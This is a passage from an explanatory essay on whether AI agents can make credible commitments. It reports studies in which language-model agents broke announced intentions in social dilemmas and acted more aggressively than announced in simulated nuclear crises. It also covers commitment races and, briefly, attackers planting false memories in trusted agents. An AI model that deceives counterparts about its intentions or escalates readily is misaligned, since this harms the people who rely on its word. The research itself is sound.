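| Weakest Link | Effort above the group's lowest is wasted | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was reliable in every game or unreliable in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke most in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick kept about 90% of its announcements about fishing and almost none about going to the bar. A buyer who had seen an agent keep its word in one kind of dealing would therefore have little idea how it would behave in another.

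Some models became more honest over the ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent announced a cheap dish in the first round and ordered an expensive one. Claude agents broke only 6% of their announcements in the second round, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. But they had switched to announcing the expensive dish and still ordered it, so they kept earning 2 each, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

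The Public Goods game produced a better result. Each player starts with 5 tokens and can put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Everyone gets 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everybody contributes everything. GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97% of its announcements to breaking 5%, but its payoff stayed near 5, so it was mostly being honest about contributing nothing. Claude went from breaking 100% to breaking 8%, and its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, so its honesty did come with more cooperation. Announcing selfish behaviour honestly still has some value because it lets others plan, and under the first view, it is what an agent that can't commit itself should do.

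In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round, even though their trust in each other averaged only 1.17 out of 5. Their bad reputation gave them no reason to change, because nobody could exclude a liar and each agent did best by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others believed. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word slightly more often, but unlike GPT-5.2, it announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. The five Llama agents therefore each earned a payoff of about 3.

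The private plans also make the April result about awareness look less surprising. In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 96% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick matched a plan that the agent had already written down. When the models had somewhere to describe their intentions, they described the breach. (The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The opening instructions also didn't mention later rounds, so an agent had no stated reason to protect its reputation in the first one.)

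In groups that mixed models, some models earned much less than others. When one Llama agent dined with four GPT agents and announced its order first, it earned an average of 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, so it ordered a cheap meal when they announced cheap ones. GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding and ordered expensive meals anyway.

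The payoffs show how often this happened. If the other four always order expensive, the Llama agent gets 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering cheap. Its average of 0.02 with Claude therefore means it ordered cheap about 52% of the time, and its average of 0.82 with GPT means about 31%. Llama lost even more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap between Llama and the others lasted all ten rounds, so seeing the others break their word did not protect it.

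When two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, Llama came out 2.85 ahead in the reported figures, which is hard to reconcile with how the two models played elsewhere. But the main risk is easy to see in trade, where a buyer's agent may turn away other suppliers because it treats an announced price as binding, while the seller's agent treats the price as open to change.

### A record of restraint

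Political scientists developed their ideas about credibility from crises that are very different from games about restaurant bills. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, each side announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time.

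Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched in 72 to 75% of turns and Gemini in 50%. When Claude chose a low-level action, it had usually announced that action accurately, with an 84% match. But 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had said. A failure to match in these games therefore often meant doing something worse than announced, rather than backing down from a threat. (Payne sorted turns by the action taken, so an abandoned nuclear threat would count as a low-level action. About 13% of Claude's low-level actions fell short of what it had announced.)

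GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it announced restraint and practised it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It lost all four of those games against other models, but won six out of eight with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular crisis scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

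In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead at turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not followed through, and Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted on turn 19 that GPT-5.2's actions had consistently differed from its announcements, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 announced a large nuclear campaign and this time chose what it had announced. It therefore did exploit its record, perhaps without planning to, but the simulation included random accidents that could make an action more extreme than the player intended, and one of these turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

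This fits the theory of reputation quite well, since a player has no reason on the last turn to protect its record. Claude and Gemini mistakenly expected past behaviour to continue after the incentives had changed. They did pay attention to past conduct, which human leaders seldom do, according to many case studies. But the simulation made past conduct unusually hard to ignore by giving them a record of the opponent's earlier signals and actions and having them assess the opponent's credibility every turn.

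Payne also argues that credibility can speed up escalation, because two sides that believe each other may both attack sooner. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Players | How credible they found each other | First nuclear action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | Highly | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Highly | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
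| Gemini against Gemini | Not very | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These results don't support a general rule. The pair with the least credibility reached the nuclear level first, and one of the two highly credible pairs played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The results do show that what a player is credible about matters more than how credible it is. Opponents can predict both a player that reliably attacks and one that reliably holds back, but they have very different reasons to escalate against each.

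Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and the few threats that succeeded came from players that had already shown they would follow through. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the models themselves, since the prompts gave them aggressive leaders to play and sometimes described an opportunity as one that might not come again. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports on a separate game with AI players controlling two nuclear-armed neighbours, argues that the cause is still unknown.

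More recent work has examined other questions instead of repeating Payne's tournament with newer models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and asks whether another language's cultural associations could make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) presents that benchmark as a way to compare current models' answers to nuclear-policy questions. Such answers are weak evidence of whether a model will stick to its own signals for 20 turns. The best evidence that newer models still break commitments is therefore Sajja and Zimmermann's contract simulations, which included GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.

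### What a reputation would attach to

The agents in these experiments kept the same name and model throughout. Outside a laboratory, the principal can change almost everything about an agent between dealings. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation therefore can't work for agents built on language models.

They list eight things that a reputation system needs. The party with the reputation has to persist over time, behave consistently and deal with people repeatedly. Others have to be able to observe what it does, and someone has to remember it. The party must also be harmed by a bad reputation, be unable to get a new identity easily, and belong to a community in which others learn from its punishment. People meet these conditions fairly well because each has one body, which they can't copy or exchange.

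An AI agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools and stored memories, and its principal can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. A supplier could build a record of reliable delivery with one model, then switch to a cheaper one that breaks more promises. It could also delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one under a new name. Someone else might copy a trusted agent's behaviour and run the copy for their own purposes. Hu and colleagues give the example of ERC-8004, a standard that ties an agent's identity to a digital wallet. The wallet stays the same when the operator replaces the software behind it, so the old reputation carries over to a different program.

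Automation also makes it much easier to build a record dishonestly. A human trader might need years to earn a good name, but an agent could keep thousands of trivial promises in a few hours and then break a large one. A record might also be misleading through no fault of the principal. An attacker can plant false memories or instructions in a trusted agent, which then works for somebody else while customers still rely on its good name.

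These problems are serious, but the conclusion that reputation can't work seems too strong for ordinary commercial agents. Hu and colleagues put great weight on whether the agent itself can suffer from punishment or learn from it. But in economists' models, reputation can work on a chain store as long as the store can lose future profits and someone who cares about those profits controls what it does. A seller that loses customers when its agent breaks promises has a good reason to choose a more reliable model or write a better prompt, even if the agent remembers nothing.

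Hu and colleagues accept that people can hold the operator responsible for many of today's agents. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate work to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may understand little of what happened and have little control over it. Some agents may eventually have no human principal, in which case a bad reputation might not deter anyone. For a supplier selling under its own name, the more immediate problem is whether customers can connect the agent's conduct with that supplier.

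### When observers might not make the connection

The repeated-dealing condition assumed that later customers know whose conduct they are judging. Suppose they link an act to the agent only with probability L. If the agent backs down, it then loses its future gains only with that probability, so following through is worthwhile if

C ≤ L × G × d/(1 − d).

For the suspension threat, the cost of following through (C) is 3 and the gain in each later dealing (G) is 4. If the weight on the next dealing (d) is 0.6, later dealings are worth 4 × 1.5 = 6 in total, so L, the share of the seller's acts that are traced back to it, must be at least 0.5. If L is lower, the seller does better to tolerate the late payment.

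| Weight on the next dealing (d) | Minimum L to suspend a late customer | Minimum L to deliver at a cost of 13 | Minimum L to deliver at a cost of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 91% | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 50% | 61% | Impossible |
| 0.75 | 25% | 30% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 10% | 32% |

(The figures for delivery assume, as before, that a reliable supplier earns 3.3 on average in later dealings if costs can rise to 13 and 2.8 if they can rise to 18.)

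A patient seller, with d = 0.9, will therefore protect its reputation even if observers identify it only one time in ten. But an impatient supplier facing a large loss won't keep its promise, however well customers can identify it. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result by Nowak and Sigmund, in which cooperation based on reputation lasts only if the probability of knowing another person's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. With a cost of 3 and a benefit of 4, the probability must exceed 75%, which is also the threshold in the first row of the table.

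An agent can also escape the consequences of a breach by changing its name, even if everyone identifies the breach correctly. Suppose the seller tolerates a late payment, saving 3, and then starts again under a new name. If new customers trust that name at once, the seller loses nothing. Customers can prevent this by distrusting newcomers. If the first customer after the change pays late because the name is unfamiliar, the seller gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4 in its next dealing. At d = 0.9, that loss is worth 3.6 now, which is more than the 3 the seller saved. At d = 0.6 it is worth only 2.4, so customers would have to distrust the new name for two dealings, raising the loss to 2.4 + 1.44 = 3.84.

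Honest newcomers face the same disadvantage. Hu and colleagues cite work by Friedman and Resnick showing that when anyone can freely take a new name, a market can't do better than an arrangement that puts newcomers at this disadvantage. A refundable deposit would also discourage agents from abandoning a name, but through a financial penalty rather than reputation.

Another remedy is to tie an agent's name to its exact configuration. Under what Hu and colleagues call configuration binding, cryptographic checks would reveal any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory, and the agent's reputation would then reset to zero. This would stop a supplier from passing off a new program as an old one, but it would also make a good reputation less valuable, because the supplier would lose it at every update.

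If u is the chance of an update before each later dealing, the weight d in the condition becomes d(1 − u). With d = 0.9 and a one-in-three chance of an update, the effective weight is 0.6, and the reputation the seller protects by suspending a customer is worth 6 instead of 36. If the chance of an update is above about 52%, suspending a customer to protect the record is no longer worthwhile, even when everyone can identify the agent. It would therefore matter a great deal whether a small correction, such as fixing a typing error in the prompt, counted as an update.

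### Many copies under one name

An agent's past conduct may not follow it, but an agent can also be blamed for something another copy did. Thousands of copies may work at once under the same name, and customers may hold one copy's breach against all of them.

A principal that runs all the copies has more reason to keep its word. Suppose a seller runs ten copies, each with its own stream of customers, and all those customers hear about one tolerated late payment. At d = 0.6, suspending the late payer now protects 60 instead of 6, so suspension is worthwhile if observers identify the seller at least 5% of the time.

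But many principals can also share one name. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey which found that most of the agents it covered ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Customers may therefore judge a seller's agent by what they have heard about the underlying model. Suppose ten firms use the same model, and a breach by one of them costs the group 6 in future trade, spread evenly. The firm that broke its commitment saves 3 and loses only 0.6, while the other nine lose 5.4 between them. Each firm has an incentive to break commitments at the others' expense, and only the company that supplies the model has much reason to stop it.

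Scale also makes a perfect record impossible. Suppose each transaction has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in an accidental breach, and the copies handle 50,000 transactions a day. They will break five commitments a day on average, and fewer than one day in a hundred will have no breaches. If customers abandoned an agent after a single breach, as they do in the simplest models of reputation, they would soon have no agents left to deal with.

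Customers would do better to judge the agent by how often it breaks its commitments. It has so many dealings that they could do this quickly, since an agent that broke one commitment in a hundred would produce about 500 breaches a day instead of five. But the July experiment suggests that they would need separate records for different kinds of dealing. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another without any change to the model, so an average over all its dealings would have misled people in both. Customers would also have to start counting again after each update, and the first to deal with a new version would be exposed to its breaches before anyone knew how often it committed them.

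## What does binding an agent to a threat gain and risk?

If customers can't rely on an agent's record, a seller could make its threat believable by giving the decision to a program that nobody at the company can override. Suppose the program closes every account still unpaid at midnight on the due date. Customers who know this don't have to wonder whether the seller would rather have 6 than 3, or how it treated other late payers. Everyone who can pay on time does, and the seller gets 10 from each of them.

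The best argument for building follow-through into an agent is that the agent then can't choose to back down. An audience cost ties a leader's hands, in Fearon's phrase, by penalizing backing down, but the leader can still do it and accept the penalty. In real crises, opponents looked mainly at whether the other side had the means and motive to act. An automatic system avoids the question of motive because a program doesn't need one to carry out a threat.

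A language model doesn't give the seller this advantage by itself. It weighs the situation each time, and the models that Shi and colleagues tested often didn't do what they had announced. To bind its agent, the seller would have to put the threat in simpler software that the model can't override, such as the billing program.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine for nuclear war. Its leaders worried that accurate American missiles launched from submarines could kill them before they ordered retaliation. In the mid-1980s they brought in a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. By most accounts, it worked like this:

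1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Sensors on the ground monitor radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks its communication links to the military leadership. If the links still work and there are no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
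4. If the links are dead, it passes the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, they send up small command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles as they fly over the country.

So people kept control of the first and last steps. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, points out that an officer many ranks below a senior commander would have made the final decision. Some former Soviet officials described a fully automatic version, but others said the military had considered one and rejected it as too dangerous.

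Perimeter is also a poor example of a threat, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Few people had heard of Perimeter when the journalist Nicholas Thompson explained how it worked in an interview published by KPBS (2009), an American broadcaster. One of its developers said that it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible, instead of launching missiles at once. If that is right, Perimeter's main benefit was to give people more time to reconsider, which is the opposite of what the billing program does.

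### Do automated threats work better?

Nobody has used an automatic launch system to win a crisis, so the best evidence comes from survey experiments. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three, with hypotheses registered in advance. Two surveyed members of the British public, 800 in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. The third surveyed 117 British members of parliament in October 2024.

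In the story, it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia, a fellow NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Everyone first read an ambiguous threat, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. Each member of the public then read one of two explicit versions, while the MPs read both. In one, Putin said that Russia would respond to any such attack by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In the other, he added that AI systems would launch it automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

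Making the threat explicit had a large effect on the public. In the 2023 sample, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows the additional effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs |
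|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a nuclear launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, could be chance |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% | Lower, but could be chance | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, could be chance |

The 2024 survey was a harder test, because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer clear. The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39% with or without automation, but were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated.

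In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) offer two explanations for this. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, and preferred not to risk being wrong. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automatic threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both are plausible, but a 9-point difference among 117 people is weak evidence for a theory.

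Most of the effect on MPs came from making the threat explicit. They estimated the chance of a launch at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the explicit one and 39.1% after the automated one. Their average opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale, was 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 respectively. A leader could therefore get much of the benefit by stating clearly what would happen, without handing control to a machine.

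Explicit threats also caused a backlash. Members of the public saw Russia as more dangerous after reading an explicit threat than after reading the ambiguous one. They were more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't add noticeably to these effects, perhaps because alarm about Russia was already high. (Schwartz and Horowitz didn't ask the MPs about this.) A country that wins one crisis with a nuclear threat may therefore face better-armed opponents in the next.

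Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the country making the threat, since it may make the target keener to back down. But an accident can also happen after the target complies. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it didn't, so respondents saw complying as reducing the danger no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. They may have backed down because they hoped Russia would switch the system off after the crisis, or simply because the machine frightened them.

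The surveys also left out the hardest practical problem, which is convincing a real opponent that the system exists, is running and can't be stopped. In the survey scenario, respondents learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on. A seller has the same problem with its billing program, because customers can read the terms but can't see whether a manager can override the program.

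### The price of a mistake

Suppose the seller does convince everyone, so that every customer pays on time. The program will still sometimes suspend a customer who has paid, for instance because a bank transfer carried the wrong reference number. Let *e* be the probability of this for each customer. The seller gets 10 when the program works and 3 when it misfires, so its average is

10(1 − *e*) + 3*e* = 10 − 7*e*.

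Without the threat, everyone pays late and the seller gets 6. The seller therefore gains by binding itself as long as *e* is below 4/7, or about 57%. A program that wrongly suspended half the customers would still pass this test, but the test counts a wrongful suspension as no worse for the seller than a justified one. A customer who has paid is entitled to the service, and if that customer is a hospital that loses its appointment system for a day, the seller could face a very large claim.

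If a misfire leaves the seller *D* worse off than an ordinary payment would, the seller averages 10 − *De*, and binding is worthwhile only if *e* is below 4/*D*.

| Cost of a misfire (*D*) | Binding pays if misfires are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 7 | 57% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 in a million |

The gain from deterrence stays at 4 per customer however bad the mistake is, so a threat with terrible consequences needs an extremely reliable trigger.

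These limits are also too high, because they compare the program with having no threat. The seller could instead have its staff decide each case. Suppose customers believe the staff less, so only 80% pay on time. The staff suspend the other 20% and never suspend anyone by mistake. The seller then averages 8 + 0.6 = 8.6. If a misfire costs 1,000, the program does better only if it misfires less than 0.14% of the time, about a third of the earlier limit.

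A seller can estimate how reliable its program is by running it on past payments. If it processes 750 of them with no wrongful suspensions, the seller can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.4%, provided that future payments resemble past ones. Nobody can test a nuclear launch system this way, because there is no comparable record of nuclear wars. Even a program with a low average error rate can be dangerous, because software often makes the same mistake everywhere at once. If the program's clock is wrong, it might suspend all 50,000 accounts in one night, whereas a clerk who saw 50,000 suspensions on the list would probably stop and ask what had happened.

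Something similar did happen on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided to wait for confirmation instead of reporting an attack to his superiors. No confirmation came, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm. Perimeter probably wouldn't have reacted to this alarm, since it relied on signs of explosions on the ground and loss of contact with the leadership. But the automatic threat in the British surveys depended on early-warning systems, the kind of equipment that failed in 1983.

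Perimeter had risks of its own. RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways in which a nuclear conflict could start inadvertently, and one was a false indication of attack from Dead Hand. (The others were a false alarm from an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia.)

An agent that threatens readily is a poor candidate for binding, because the number of threats matters as well as the reliability of each. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes how readily the models in Payne's simulation made nuclear threats. If the models had been unable to withdraw them, almost every game would have carried a risk of automatic nuclear war.

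### When the other side can bind itself too

So far only one side has been able to bind itself. Now suppose two agents are in a dispute and each can either bind itself to insist on its demand or stay ready to yield. The table shows what an agent gets in each case.

| | Other side is ready to yield | Other side is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is ready to yield | 5 | 2 |
| Agent is bound | 8 | −10 |

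If the other side binds itself with probability *p*, an agent that binds itself averages 8(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 8 − 18*p*. An agent that stays ready to yield averages 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 5 − 3*p*. Binding is better only if *p* is below 0.2.

If neither side can see whether the other has bound itself, and both reason this way, the only stable outcome that treats them alike is for each to bind itself one time in five. Both then get −10 in 4% of disputes, and each averages 4.4 instead of the 5 it would get if neither could bind itself.

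If one agent can bind itself first and show the other that it has, the other must choose between 2 and −10. It yields, and the first agent gets 8, so each side has a reason to hurry. But suppose the news reaches the other side only with probability *v*, and the other side binds itself too if it hears nothing. The first agent then averages 8*v* − 10(1 − *v*), which is better than the peaceful 5 only if *v* is above 83%.

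Price limits raise the same problem with lower stakes. In the supply case, the goods cost the seller 6 and are worth 15 to the buyer, so they have 9 to share. Suppose flexible agents settle on a price of 10.5, which gives each side 4.5. If the seller's agent can't go below 13 and the buyer's agent is flexible, the seller gains 7 and the buyer gains 2. If instead the buyer's agent can't go above 8 and the seller's agent is flexible, the buyer gains 7 and the seller gains 2. If both limits are fixed, there is no deal and both sides get 0.

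Binding is now worthwhile as long as the other side does it less than 56% of the time. If both sides bind themselves that often, 31% of their negotiations fail and they average a payoff of 3.1 instead of 4.5. Because a failed deal does much less damage than the −10 payoff in the more dangerous game, agents risk it more often. They end up losing about 31% of what they could have had, compared with 12% in that game.

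Political scientists have studied the same problem in public demands. In Fearon's account, a public threat works because the opponent learns from it how resolved the leader is. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) shows that a public commitment can give a leader bargaining power even when both sides already know everything about each other. Like the fixed price limit, it works by changing what the leader is willing to accept.

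In their earlier model, from 2005, both negotiators can do this. If going back on a public demand would do them similar political damage, each does better to make a high demand whatever the other does. The demands are then incompatible, and both negotiators would be better off if neither could make public demands. The dispute game has the same structure if a clash leaves both sides with 3 instead of −10. Binding then brings 8 instead of 5 against a flexible opponent and 3 instead of 2 against a bound one, so both sides bind themselves and get 3 each, rather than the 5 each they would get if both stayed flexible. Under this model, negotiators have a good reason to meet in secret, where they can change their minds without political damage.

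### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries about a more extreme version of this problem. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, as on the first view. Such agents give in to credible threats because giving in is better than being punished. They also make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. An agent that commits early can therefore control what later agents do, so each has a reason to commit first.

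Committing "early" means committing while knowing little about the other agents, which need not be earlier by the clock. Once an agent has learned that a rival is bound, it will want to yield, so it does better to commit before it finds out. In this race, each agent therefore gains by making permanent decisions while it still knows very little, even though they would all be better off if everyone learned more first.

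Kokotajlo imagines two very capable AIs that both decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

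This could happen even between two AIs that both mean to be fair. Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11.67. Each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments prevent either from lowering its demand.

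One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AIs too. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could change its own code to bind itself far more completely than a person can, and could more easily prove that it had done so. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet others who would learn from their weakness. Another objection is that a capable AI would see the danger and choose a better commitment. The reply is that the race pushes it to commit before it is wise enough to do that. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. It probably isn't yet in ordinary commerce, because a seller can usually rewrite its agent's instructions when a negotiation goes wrong.

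The proposed solutions are still shaky. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about superintelligent AI, originally argued that an AI could escape the pressure by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster.

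In the example, the two demands overlap by only 1.67 units, and the war comes from the decision to punish any excess without limit. B could instead bind itself to a proportionate response. If A demands 6.67 and B accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, A averages slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair. If A demands 9, B accepts slightly less than 56% of the time. Two AIs with different ideas of fairness would then sometimes fail to agree, but they wouldn't be locked into a war.

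With this rule, B still refuses 3.33 units about one time in four. The rule also works only if A learns of it before binding itself to a demand, so B still has a reason to commit early. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to avoid such races to commit first, while Kokotajlo is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. If people leave the problem for later AIs to solve, they could build bad commitments into early ones in the meantime.

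## Which rules could be built into an AI agent?

The designer of an AI agent has to settle these questions before the agent deals with its first customer. One of them is how much the agent should lose by backing down. A penalty of just over 3 would make it suspend a late customer, but whether its principal should want that is a separate question.

### How large the penalty should be

Political scientists have studied the same choice for citizens and their leader. In their model, two countries, Home and Foreign, share a resource worth 1. Home's leader privately learns the probability *p* of winning a war, then either keeps the current division or starts a crisis. In a crisis, Foreign offers a new division, and the leader either accepts it, which counts as backing down, or fights for the whole resource. Before any of this happens, Home's citizens fix the leader's chance of staying in office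 after each outcome, but they can't see the terms of a settlement. The leader values staying in office as much as the entire resource.

Suppose Home starts with 0.4 of the resource and its leader feels only half of the country's losses from a war. These are the citizens' best schemes for a war with small losses and a war with large ones.

| | War costs each country 0.1 | War costs Home 0.5 and Foreign 0.3 |
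|---|---|---|
| Leader stays in office if there is no crisis | 100% | 100% |
| Leader stays in office after settling | 80% | 55% |
| Leader stays in office after fighting | 75% | 65% |
| Foreign's offer | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Leaders who start a crisis | *p* above 0.5 | *p* above 0.55 |
| Leaders who fight | *p* above 0.7 | None |

When the losses from war are small, Foreign offers 0.60 and takes the risk that the most confident leaders will fight. Punishing leaders who settle wouldn't improve the offer and would cause more wars. The citizens therefore want the leader to fight only when they would choose to themselves, which is when *p* − 0.1 exceeds 0.6, or *p* is above 0.7. A leader who feels half the losses would fight whenever *p* was above 0.65. Making settlement 5 points safer for the leader's career raises that threshold to 0.7.

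When war is very destructive, punishing a leader for retreating helps Home. If settling and fighting were equally good for the leader's career, even a leader certain of victory would accept a settlement of 0.75, because fighting would bring 1 minus 0.25 in war losses. Foreign would then offer no more than 0.75. Making settlement worse for the leader by 0.10 raises the necessary offer to 0.85. Foreign still prefers offering this to fighting, so Home gets more without a war.

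In both cases, a leader who starts a crisis and then settles does worse than one who never started it. Foreign makes generous offers because it expects leaders with poor prospects to stay out. If settling carried no penalty, those leaders would start crises too, and Foreign would offer less. A principal could copy this part of the scheme by penalizing its agent for every threat, whether or not the agent carries it out.

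### When the leader is a program

A leader who sends others to fight still feels some of the cost, but an AI agent may feel none. Let *c* be the cost of war to Home, *f* the cost to Foreign, *y* Home's initial share and *g* the fraction of Home's cost that the leader feels. The best reward for settling instead of fighting is

(1 − *g*)*c* if 2*c* + *f* is below 1 − *y*, and

(1 − *y* − *f*)/2 − *gc* if it is above.

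A negative result means a penalty. In the costly war, an agent that counts the whole cost (*g* = 1) needs a 35-point penalty for settling, while one that counts none of it (*g* = 0) needs a 15-point reward. In the model, an agent with *g* = 0 never needs a penalty for retreating, because it is already too willing to fight. An agent has *g* = 0 if its principal judges it only by the share of customers who pay on time, since losing a customer doesn't lower its score. The principal should correct the score before considering penalties for leniency.

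A program may not respond to a penalty at all. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which don't work on software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also doubts that incentives designed for people will control agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. A principal can include a penalty in the agent's goal, but instructing the agent how to behave would be simpler.

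The principal can also read every settlement its agent makes, which the citizens could not. When the citizens in the model can see the terms, they dismiss any leader who settles for too little. In the cheap-war example, this raises Foreign's offer from 0.60 to 0.75 and ends the fighting. The equivalent for an AI agent is a minimum price in its instructions. But only Home can fix its scheme in advance in the model, so it leaves out deals that fail when both sides set limits that don't overlap.

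The citizens in the model also stick to their scheme, and Foreign knows what that scheme is. But a principal can rewrite its agent's instructions as soon as a threat fails or a promise becomes burdensome, so the principal needs some way to show that it won't.

### Making a commitment hold

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how very advanced AI systems might make commitments to one another without a strong outside authority: code that others can read, arbitrators, networks of mutual trust, automatic devices, delegation to an agent with different goals, and repeated dealings. Leskelä asks whether each method can handle many kinds of commitment, whether it depends on how the AI works, and whether it takes more resources than the deals are worth. Other researchers have proposed deposits and self-executing contracts, which commercial agents could also use.

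Building a rule into an agent is a form of delegation. For example, a company might tell its manager to stay in a market even at a loss, so that the manager will fight a competitor when the owners would rather give way. Leskelä notes that this works only if outsiders can verify the manager's goals, so it must be combined with one of the other methods.

**Reputation** can keep an agent honest only if the agent will have later dealings and can't cheaply replace its identity. Leskelä adds that if stakes rise over time, even an agent that plans to cheat later has reason to be honest while they are low. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows how a good reputation can also create temptation, because customers entrust more money to a well-regarded agent, which gives it more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 10% of the money it handles, could run off with 50%, and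 would pay 5 to start again under a new name. If it handles 10, cheating brings 5 − 5 = 0 and honesty brings 1. If it handles 100, cheating brings 50 − 5 = 45 and honesty brings 10. Future business may still be worth more than the difference of 35, but the more money the agent is trusted with, the more future business it needs to have a reason to stay honest.

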